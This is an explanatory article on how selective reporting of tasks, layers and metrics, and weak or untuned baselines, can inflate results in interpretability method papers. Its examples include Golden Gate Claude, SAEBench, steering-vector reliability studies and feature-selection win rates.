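# Selective task reporting and weak baselines in interpretability method papers

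## What an interpretability method paper compares

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs, and sometimes to use that knowledge to control them. Many publications in the field are method papers, whose main contribution is a new technique. Their authors usually argue by comparison: the new technique finds a concept inside a model, or changes what the model does, better than the alternatives. Researchers call an existing or simple technique that they use for comparison a baseline. (In attribution research, which traces an output back to parts of the input, the word can also mean a reference input such as an all-black image, and Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, use it that way.)

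Such a comparison can mislead a reader even if every number in it is correct. The Golden Gate Claude demonstration is a useful first example because it became famous with very little comparison to alternatives.

For 24 hours in May 2024, the AI company Anthropic let the public talk to an altered version of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), researchers had found a pattern of activity that appears when the model processes a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and had strengthened it. When asked how to spend $10, the altered model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post the next day, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) reported asking for pet pelican names and getting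 "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. Two days before the demonstration, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* how they found this pattern and millions of others.

Christopher Potts, a researcher at Stanford University, objected in 2026 that Anthropic had not tested the technique against robust baselines. The obvious baseline is simply prompting the model to bring up the bridge. Potts is not a neutral party, because he co-authored *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which found that prompting steers models better than Anthropic's kind of technique does. Anthropic did stress that the demonstration involved no hidden instruction to play a bridge and no extra training, but that doesn't show whether a one-line instruction would have produced much the same replies.

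### How the methods work

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Most of the methods at issue are based on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that activations for a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge lie further along a "bridge direction" than those for a sentence about soup. The methods differ mainly in how they find the direction.

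The simplest recipe is the difference-in-means vector, or DiffMean. A researcher collects some texts about the bridge and some texts about other things, runs the model on all of them, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{w} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}^{+}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{h}^{-})$$

Here **h**⁺ stands for the activations on bridge texts and **h**⁻ for the activations on the rest. A linear probe needs the same labelled texts but finds the direction **w** by training a linear classifier. The classifier converts the dot product of **h** and **w** into a probability, and training adjusts **w** so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

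A researcher can take the dot product of the direction **w** with new activations to score how strongly the bridge is present in a text. The researcher can also replace **h** with **h** + α**w** while the model is running, which pushes its output toward the bridge. Changing a model's output by altering its activations is called steering, and α, which sets the strength of the push, is the steering factor. The researcher has to choose α carefully, because too small a value has no visible effect and too large a value ruins the text.

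Golden Gate Claude used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labelled texts. An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train to take a model's activations **x** apart and put them back together:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature *i* has a direction **e**ᵢ for reading it, a direction **d**ᵢ for writing it back, and a strength *f*ᵢ. Training penalises both the gap between **x** and its reconstruction and the total strength of the active features, so the network learns to rebuild each vector from a few features out of a very large set. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token.

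This training does not name the features. Finding out what feature number 31,164,353 responds to requires looking at the texts on which it is most active. Because there are millions of features, another language model usually does this and writes a short description, called the feature label. A researcher who searches the dictionary for "Golden Gate Bridge" relies on these labels, which are guesses.

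Templeton and colleagues steered the model by clamping a feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value at every token. They did not change the part of the activations that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and they let the rest of the model run as usual. When they clamped the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. At around a hundred times the maximum, features typically made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token over and over.

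Prompting and fine-tuning can also get a model to talk about the bridge, without using directions. Prompting, as above, puts an instruction in the input. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on example answers that mention the bridge, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, two thin matrices of width 8 hold only 65,536 in total.

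### Detection and control

Templeton and colleagues set out to show, for each feature they examined, that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. Method papers tend to claim one or both of these, detection and control, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. On AxBench, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts but second from last at steering. A direction that separates two sets of text well may not be one the model uses when it generates text.

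The usual score for detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen text containing the concept higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Suppose a method gives three texts about the Golden Gate Bridge the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three other texts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It orders eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends heavily on the choice of other texts, because texts about the Golden Gate Bridge are much easier to distinguish from texts about soup than from texts about other suspension bridges.

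Templeton and colleagues used a narrower test for the bridge feature. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand of the feature's activations from 0 to 3 by how well the surrounding text matched the description. The text around strong activations matched very well. Because this test covers only texts where the feature is active, it can't reveal texts about the bridge where the feature is inactive, and the researchers acknowledged that they had found this harder to measure. As a basic check, they tested the feature on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and it responded strongly each time.

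Steering has no answer key, so researchers commonly turn to an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Wu and colleagues had theirs give each output a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, for how well it relates to the instruction, and for fluency. They then took the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

If any of the marks is zero, the score is zero. An answer about spending $10 that recommends the bridge toll might get 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for a score of 1.5. An output that only repeats the word "bridge" might get full marks for the concept and still score zero. Since the steering factor affects all of these marks, a method's score depends as much on how carefully someone chose the factor as on the direction.

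### What Anthropic compared

These terms make the objection to Golden Gate Claude checkable. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the model's own built-in units, and found the features easier to interpret. In an appendix, they also compared steering methods on seven concepts. For each concept, they built a DiffMean vector from the few texts they had used to find the feature, tuned its factor by hand, and looked at the results. The vector steered about as well as the feature for two concepts, gender bias and agreement. Only the feature gave useful results for the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. They did not include the bridge among the seven concepts or compare the features with prompting or fine-tuning.

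The score of five to two deserves little weight. The researchers chose the seven concepts from those on which feature steering had already worked, so the comparison could not include a case where the feature failed and the simple vector succeeded. Most of the vectors were also built from only one or two examples of a concept, whereas Wu and colleagues later used 144 labelled texts per concept. The researchers disclose all of this in the appendix and concede that with more data the simpler methods may do as well as features or better. In the main text they write, "We haven't rigorously evaluated our features against other steering methods." They say the experiments were meant to show that features have the effects one would expect from their descriptions, and the features did not need to beat a prompt for that purpose.

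Potts is therefore right that the comparison with prompting was missing, though the researchers had not claimed to beat prompting. The omission matters more for later work. By early 2025, as Wu and colleagues noted, researchers were increasingly using SAEs to find steering vectors, and anyone choosing a steering method needs to know whether a sentence of instructions would work better.

### The reported advantage

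The headline of a typical comparison is a single number. Write *T* for the set of tasks that the authors report, *B* for the set of baselines they report, and *s* for a score. The reported advantage is the new method's score minus the best reported baseline's score, averaged over the reported tasks:

$$A = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Big(s_{\text{new}}(t) - \max_{b \in B} s_b(t)\Big)$$

A "task" here can be a concept to steer toward, a layer, a model or a metric. The authors choose both the tasks *T* and the baselines *B*, and may choose either badly.

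Selective task reporting means publishing results only for the tasks, layers, models or metrics on which the method does well. This changes which score differences go into the average. A weak baseline is a poorly chosen or poorly tuned comparison technique, so beating it shows little. Using one lowers the baseline score that is subtracted from the method's score. Leaving out a strong baseline has the same effect, because the best baseline score then comes from a weaker set.

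The scores in this table are invented. They are judge's ratings from 0 to 2 for steering a model toward four concepts.

| Concept | New method | DiffMean, default factor | DiffMean, tuned factor | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Cooking | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Sarcasm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Code errors | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the full table, prompting is the best baseline for every concept. The new method's scores differ from prompting's by +0.2, 0, −0.6 and −0.6. The reported advantage is the mean of these differences, −0.25, so the new method does worse than prompting on average.

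If the paper reports only the bridge and cooking, the new method's advantage becomes +0.10, even with all the baselines included. If it reports all four concepts but leaves out prompting, the new method beats the tuned DiffMean vector by 0.05, or by 0.30 if that vector uses the default factor instead. If it reports only the two concepts and uses an untuned DiffMean vector as the only baseline, the advantage is +0.70, although every score used to calculate it is accurate.

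Selective reporting and weak baselines can arise without dishonesty. A researcher may develop a method on a handful of concepts, then use the ones where it works as the paper's examples because they illustrate it best. The researcher may also spend months adjusting the new method but only an afternoon on the baseline, running it once with its default settings. Picking the best of several noisy results also raises the reported average, even when the method is no better than the methods it is compared with.

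Weak baselines are easier for a reader to spot than selective task reporting. A reader who sees no prompting column can ask for one, or write a prompt and test it. A reader can detect poor tuning only if the authors report how they chose the baseline's settings. An omitted concept may leave no trace unless the tasks came from a task suite (a fixed set of tests meant to be run together), which lets a reader count the missing tasks.

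## Reporting only the tasks where a method wins

Suppose a new steering method is tested on eight tasks and is exactly as good as the best baseline on all of them. The measured scores will still differ, because the test prompts are a sample, the model's outputs are partly random, and the LLM judge is not perfectly consistent. Let the eight score differences be independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points.

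A group that reports all eight tasks should expect an average advantage of zero. A group that reports only its best three should expect a good deal more. If one draws eight numbers from a standard normal distribution and sorts them, the largest three have expected values of 1.42, 0.85 and 0.47. The expected advantage is therefore

$$2 \times \frac{1.42 + 0.85 + 0.47}{3} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

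Significance tests offer little protection. Each task has a 5% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test by luck, so the chance that at least one of the eight passes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Testing the average of the three reported tasks gives false positives even more often. A reader who thinks the three reported tasks were the whole experiment will calculate a standard error of 2/√3, or 1.15 points, and call any average above 1.9 points significant. The average of the best three of eight tasks exceeds 1.9 points by luck nearly half the time.

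The spurious gain is proportional to the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points instead of 2, it falls to just under 0.5, which is one reason to want large test sets. But a method can also really work better on some tasks than others. If it works on sarcasm and fails on code errors, reporting only sarcasm gives a result that will replicate on sarcasm but mislead anyone who wants to steer toward something else. Repeating the same test is enough to detect a gain selected from noise, but detecting one selected from real variation requires testing on new tasks or new models.

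### Layers, models, metrics and examples

Besides tasks, researchers can choose layers, models and metrics after seeing the results. A group that tries five layers of two models and scores each with two metrics has 20 numbers to pick from. The largest of 20 independent draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.7 points in the example above.

These 20 numbers would not be independent, though, since neighbouring layers hold similar activations. If every pair of score differences has the same correlation ρ, the expected gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), because noise shared by all the options doesn't affect which one scores best. At a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain falls from 3.7 points to about 1.9. Picking the best of 20 layers therefore inflates the result less than picking the best of 20 unrelated tasks.

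For layers and steering factors, researchers also have a simple remedy. They can choose the setting on one part of the data and report the score on another. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, split each dataset 40–10–50 and used the 10% portion to choose the layer. This is harder to do with tasks, because a researcher who drops half of them for poor results can't fix the problem by collecting new prompts for the other half.

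Example outputs are the extreme case. If a method produces a striking reply 5% of the time, a researcher who reads 60 replies will find about three to print. They prove that the reply is possible and leave its frequency open. (Golden Gate Claude largely escaped this problem for a day, because members of the public chose the prompts.)

### What counts of successes can show

Genomics papers that use interpretability methods rely heavily on printed examples. Researchers train neural networks to predict, for example, where a protein binds to DNA, and then use an interpretability method to mark the letters of the sequence that mattered. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) searched for papers from 2010 to 2025 that use such methods and found 3,575. They used a language model to extract the evaluation practices from each full text. One author checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model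 on 98% of the entries.

In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. In nearly half, they relied on looking at the results and judging whether they made sense, and in only 2.81% did they test an insight in the laboratory. Most papers reported one to three cases in which the output matched known biology, typically without stating how many cases the researchers had examined or whether any had failed to match. Most of these papers probably apply existing methods rather than introduce new ones, so the figures describe how the field uses interpretability methods more than how the people who develop them behave.

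Zhou and colleagues ran the test that those papers lacked, using five proteins, three genomic models, five interpretability methods and more than 88,000 sequences whose true binding sites are listed in a database. For each sequence, they measured the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the true site and the stretch that a method marked as most important. On one of the models, the median overlap for the protein CTCF, which binds a long and distinctive pattern, exceeded 0.5 for every method. For MAX, which they had also picked as an easy case, medians were between 0.2 and 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, most sequences scored close to zero. They could still easily find a sequence on which a method marked the site precisely, and they show one next to a failure.

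The methods also disagreed with one another. No pair had an average rank correlation above 0.4. On the 20 most important positions, the closest pair had an average overlap of 0.494, measured as shared positions divided by positions that either method selected. Two lists of 20 with that score share about 13 positions, so Zhou and colleagues understate the agreement when they describe it as fewer than half of the positions. The near-zero results for SP1 and TBP are also ambiguous. Both proteins bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, and if a model predicts from that mix alone, even a faithful method would not find a binding site.

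*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to such a census for steering. Representation engineering is their term for finding how a model represents a concept and changing that representation to control behaviour, which includes steering. They reviewed more than 130 papers and counted how many succeeded and how many failed for each type of concept.

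| What the papers tried to steer | Successes | Failures | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level behaviours, such as honesty | 56 | 8 | 88% |
| Tasks the model carries out | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| Language or style of the text | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| What the model knows or believes | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Topic or content of the output | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Values, goals and ethics | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| Grammar, such as verb forms | 6 | 0 | 100% |

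In total there are 107 successes and 14 failures. In a second count, by experiment, the seven most popular concepts have 83 successes and two failures, including 17 successes and no failures for harmfulness and 16 successes and no failures for toxicity. These numbers are good evidence that researchers can steer such concepts at least some of the time, since 17 experiments on harmfulness are unlikely to all be flukes.

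These counts are poor evidence of how often a new attempt will work because, as Wehner and colleagues warn, researchers are less likely to publish failures. Suppose that half of all attempts to steer high-level behaviours succeed, and that researchers publish every success but only one failure in seven. Readers would then see seven successes for each failure, the same ratio as 56 to 8. They would also see that ratio if 87.5% of attempts succeeded and researchers published every result.

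In their count by experiment, Wehner and colleagues define success as a significant improvement over the uncontrolled model. This further limits what the count shows, because a steering vector can meet that definition and still do worse than a one-line prompt. Successes also do not always replicate. Wehner and colleagues list three papers that control sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and two that could not reproduce the effect.

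### Steering methods on more behaviours and models

Tan and colleagues looked for failures of contrastive activation addition that don't show up in averages. Rimsky and colleagues had introduced this popular steering method in 2023 and demonstrated it on a small set of behaviours. It steers with a DiffMean vector built from questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour.

They tried it on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They used the datasets from the original work and, to guard against favourable selection, added three drawn at random from each category of a large collection of persona tests. For every question, they applied the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how much the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour. They call the slope of this preference against vector strength steerability.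 A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

On every dataset, steerability varied widely from question to question, and some questions had negative slopes. On several datasets almost half did, as one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details. For example, some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was labelled "B" than when it was "A", even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Earlier papers had reported averages over questions, and an average can be well above zero even when a large minority of inputs move in the wrong direction.

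When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, datasets that were easy to steer with the usual prompt tended to stay easy to steer, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Largely the same datasets were steerable in both models (0.77), so steerability seemed to depend more on the behaviour than on the model.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same mixture with vectors built from seven kinds of prompt, all of which had a positive effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering worked better where the activation differences in the training examples pointed in similar directions, which a researcher can check before steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) counts multiple-choice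 questions among the constrained settings in which steering vectors have been shown to work, so they are not an especially harsh test.

The results of other methods depend heavily on the model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reran three methods that had originally been tested on only a few models each. One of them, DoLa, is meant to make a model more truthful. It compares the final layer's next-token probabilities with those from an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen between the two. The original paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models.

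Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, it raised single-answer accuracy from 0.26 to 0.32 for the original Llama 7B and from 0.23 to 0.26 for Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy did not change for five models and fell for three, with the largest drop for Qwen 2 72B (from 0.44 to 0.39). On FACTOR, a second factuality test, the original Llama gained five points, no other model gained more than one, and Pythia lost three. Even for the original Llama, the gain on one TruthfulQA metric was about half of what DoLa's inventors had reported, because they had summed raw scores as if they were log-probabilities.

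The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector averages the outputs of selected attention heads (components that move information between tokens) over prompts that contain examples of a task, such as naming capitals. Adding it to a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task. A task vector is similar but copies the activations of a whole layer. Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, with up to 36 models from 14 families, and measured how often the vector reached at least 90% of the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. Function vectors reached this threshold in 20% of model–task combinations with settings close to the original ones, and in 52% after an extensive search for better settings. Task vectors reached it in 35%, though they worked reasonably well on all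 seven of the larger models.

The selection in this study favours the methods, because the researchers used the best layer and settings they found for each model and task. By the arithmetic above, this should inflate the scores, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the remaining failures. For function vectors, they used only 50 word pairs per task, which is too few to detect small differences but enough to detect a collapse in performance. It remains unclear why some models respond and others don't. The researchers looked at architecture and training stages and found no pattern.

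### Which SAEBench metrics papers report

For SAEs, the standard task suite is SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built from eight metrics:

- **Loss recovered:** how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.
- **Automated interpretability:** how well a language model can predict, from a feature's label, which texts activate the feature.
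- **Sparse probing:** how accurately a classifier detects a concept when it may use only one or a few features.
- **Absorption:** how often a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails on words that a more specific feature has taken over.
- **RAVEL:** whether changing features can alter one fact and leave related ones alone, for instance placing Paris in Japan while its people still speak French.
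- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing features removes knowledge of hazardous biology without damaging other knowledge.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether deleting a few features removes a bias, such as the use of gender to guess a profession.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether deleting the features for one class harms the classifier for that class and spares the others.

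The choice of metrics can decide which SAE looks best. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs and found that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes, led on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels but did slightly worse than other designs on the older measures of reconstruction. Two papers could therefore report accurate numbers for the same SAEs and recommend different ones. Researchers also choose the sparsity level, the number of features active at once, and many of the scores change with it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise testing each new method at several sparsity levels.

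Five papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much the reporting varies. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes a short extra round of training for existing SAEs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines several SAEs into one. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines what goes wrong in narrow SAEs when features are correlated. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) rescales the activations before training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes a comparison of SAEs trained on activations rescaled this way.

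The table is based on each paper's description of its SAEBench evaluation, and for the 2026 paper it covers only that comparison. A dash means the description does not name the metric, though the researchers may still have run it. "Yes" in brackets marks a metric covered only by a paper's general statement that it reports the rest of the suite.

| Paper | Loss recovered | Automated interp. | Sparse probing | Absorption | RAVEL | Unlearning | SCR | TPP |
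|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* | (yes) | (yes) | yes | yes | (yes) | – | yes | yes |
| *Feature Hedging* | – | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | – | – | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |

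Only sparse probing appears in every row. Several of the gaps have an ordinary explanation, and none shows that anyone hid a bad result. The ensembling paper leaves out unlearning because that metric needs instruction-tuned models, which it did not use. The whitening paper says it selected its metrics because they stay robust on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Compute may also matter, since SCR and TPP need only the SAE and stored activations, whereas RAVEL requires running the language model. The paper on extra training names seven metrics and reports mixed results, with some SAEs improving on SCR and TPP but getting worse on RAVEL and unlearning. A table without RAVEL and unlearning would not have shown those losses.

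Reporting all eight metrics would not settle the matter, because some are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-authored SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. One test trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points each. On nine metric settings, each starting point produced a different best variant. If the variants were equally good, chance alone would produce three different winners three times in eight. SCR and TPP had a worse problem. At some settings their scores fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both. RAVEL and the larger version of sparse probing, the two evaluations in the 2026 paper's comparison, were among those that did best in the audit, so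 a shorter list of metrics can be more reliable.

The audit also suggests that a researcher could gain more by choosing among metrics when the SAEs being compared are similar. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the metrics broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For the four similar variants, the correlation was 0.08. Many SAE papers propose small changes to an existing design, and for these, picking the best of several metrics is close to picking the best of several independent tasks.

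### How the evaluation moves automated interpretability scores

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much the choices made in automated interpretability change the scores. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features per experiment. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the language model that writes the feature labels, and the wording of the labels. They also compared different SAEs and scored everything with four metrics. Two of these were simulation, in which a language model predicts from the label how active the feature is at each token, and detection, in which it predicts only which texts activate the feature.

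On every metric and both models, the four evaluation choices together explained more of the variance in scores than the choice of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw of examples alone explained 59% of the variance, while the choice of SAE explained less than 7%. The SAE's share was highest for detection on Apertus, at 11%, but the collection of texts explained 50% there.

The researchers also calculated how much of the variance in scores reflects stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the score reveals almost nothing lasting about the feature. Across random draws, the value for detection was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, and the value for simulation was slightly below zero on both. Under either metric, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much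 as two random selections would, so a list of the ten highest-scoring features is largely a product of chance. Rewording the labels changed the scores far less, with values above 0.8 for both metrics.

Comparisons of SAEs by automated interpretability may be more reliable than scores for individual features, because papers usually compare averages over many features, and averaging cancels much of the noise. Van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores were stable under most conditions. In Chanin's audit, repeating SAEBench's version of the test on one SAE with different random seeds gave a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. Averaging is less effective against differences between collections of texts, which can shift the mean itself. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since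 a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia, but scores for individual features were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text. The experiments used one scoring model and one layer per language model, so the exact shares of variance may not hold elsewhere.

### Win rates in feature selection

Few interpretability methods have long records, because the field is young. Feature selection is an older, related field. Its methods choose which input variables (not SAE features) a predictive model should use, such as which 50 genes out of thousands. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 papers from 1994 to 2025 on filter methods, which score the variables without training the predictive model. They defined a paper's win rate as the percentage of its datasets on which the new methods beat every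 baseline.

| Period | Datasets | Baselines | New methods | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 75.7% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 68.5% |

The figures are averages per paper. In a linear regression, the numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods together explained 33% of the variance in win rates. Win rates fell as the numbers of datasets and baselines increased, and rose with the number of new methods. Ebiele and colleagues suggest that readers should suspect selection when a paper's method clearly beats many baselines on many datasets.

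Part of the fall in reported win rates is expected, because adding baselines lowers the win rate even in honest papers. If *m* new methods and *b* baselines are all equally good, a new method comes first on *m*/(*m* + *b*) of datasets. With the averages in the table, that is roughly 43%, 34% and 15% for the three periods. The reported rates stayed far above these levels, and the gap looks no smaller in the 2020s than in the 2010s. The gap could come from real progress, selection or both.

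The link between win rate and the number of datasets is more suggestive, since testing on more datasets should not by itself change the expected win rate. Selection would produce this link because it is easier to find three datasets on which a method always wins than eleven. The field's growth would also produce it, because later papers use more datasets and face stronger competitors. The regression cannot separate these explanations with 28 hand-picked papers, three of which have no win rate. Ebiele and colleagues also recorded the most favourable configuration when a paper reported several, which raises all the win rates.

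In one of their examples, a 2024 paper tested a new method on eight datasets, including nci9, a difficult cancer dataset that only four of the 28 papers used. The method reached 58.33% accuracy on nci9, slightly behind an older technique at 60%. Its average over all eight datasets was 83.95%. Without nci9 the average would have been 87.61%, and without the three hardest datasets it would have been 92.61%. The baselines' averages would probably have risen too, so these increases are not gains over the baselines. But leaving out nci9 would also have removed a dataset on which the new method lost.

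## What prompting and other simple baselines rule out

Suppose a new method finds a "coffee" direction in a language model. The direction detects texts about coffee with an AUROC of 0.98, and steering along it makes the model write about coffee. The method may have found how the model represents coffee. Alternatively, the word "coffee" alone may be enough to identify the texts, any method might have done as well with the same labelled examples, or the researchers may have searched so many directions that one was bound to fit. Each simple baseline tests one of these other explanations, and most are easy to run.

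| Baseline | Examples needed | Training needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none | none | text input and output |
| Fine-tuning | example answers | many updates to the model's weights | weights |
| DiffMean | labelled texts | none | activations |
| Linear probe | labelled texts | a small classifier | activations |
| Word counts | labelled texts | a small classifier | none |
| Raw neurons | labelled texts | none | activations |
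| Partly random SAE | none | about as much as the SAE itself | activations |

### Baselines for steering

For the prompting baseline, researchers write an instruction or have a model write one. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) follow the procedure of Wu and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt telling the model to work a topic such as baseball into every reply, and the researchers put it before the user's request. This baseline has no steering factor to tune. If the prompt does as well as a steering vector, access to the activations gave the researchers no more control than prompting did.

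The unsteered model is an even simpler baseline. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked three models which of two round objects was more similar to a third, and tried to steer the answers toward similarity of size or of kind (fruit and vegetables against manufactured things). Without steering, and with a prompt that mentioned neither size nor kind, the models already judged mostly by kind, so a vector meant to steer them toward kind could score well even if it had no effect.

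Fine-tuning matters most as a baseline when the new method also learns from examples. If LoRA does as well with the same examples, the examples are enough to explain the success, and the result doesn't specifically support the idea that the concept is a direction. However, LoRA requires a training run that passes through the whole model and an extra set of stored weights for each concept.

DiffMean uses the same labelled texts and intervenes at the same place as most steering methods, but finds its direction by subtracting mean activations. Comparing against it therefore tests whether a more elaborate way of finding the direction is worth the extra effort. DiffMean is also easy to run badly. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) started from a popular recipe that uses only the last token's activations. Averaging over all the tokens worked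 much better, because a concept such as coffee can appear anywhere in a sentence. Keeping the default recipe for this task would have produced a weak baseline.

### Baselines for detection

The word-count baseline is a linear classifier trained on how often each word occurs in each text. It takes seconds to run on a laptop and involves no language model. If it matches the new method, the labels could have been recovered from the vocabulary, and the experiment doesn't show that the model represents anything beyond the words it has read. Harder test texts can help separate the two. If the label is whether a text is about coffee, for example, the test set might include descriptions of an espresso bar that avoid the obvious words, and texts that mention a coffee table but have nothing to do with the drink.

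A linear probe on raw activations tests whether a method such as an SAE improves detection. If the probe does as well as the method, the concept was already easy to read from the activations. A probe that beats word counts shows that the activations hold more than vocabulary. As on AxBench, though, good detection did not bring good steering in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments. Their probes reached 100% accuracy on training and test data for every model and topic, but still steered poorly. The topics were specific words and phrases such as "coffee" and "San Francisco", so a simple word search would probably have come close to 100% too.

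For the raw-neuron baseline, a researcher picks the model's own unit that best separates the labelled texts. This tests whether learning a dictionary of features was necessary. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Fereidouni and colleagues, who found that SAE features are more specific to single concepts than individual neurons are. But an SAE offers many more candidates, so its best feature can score higher by chance. Activation vectors at one layer of Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, and an SAE for that layer may have 73,728 features. If every candidate's score were independent noise, the best of 2,304 would lie about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 73,728 about 4.3.

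A random control with the same number of features removes that advantage. Researchers can also replace the steering vector with a random vector of the same length, to test whether any vector of that length would change the output. A model with random weights tests whether a result depends on anything the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that earlier researchers had found features even when they trained SAEs on transformers with random weights.

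### Prompting against four interpretability methods

Bhalla and colleagues first posted their comparison in 2024, and the models they used are now old (GPT2-small, Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b). It is still useful because it compared prompting and steering vectors with four methods that researchers had mostly used to interpret models.

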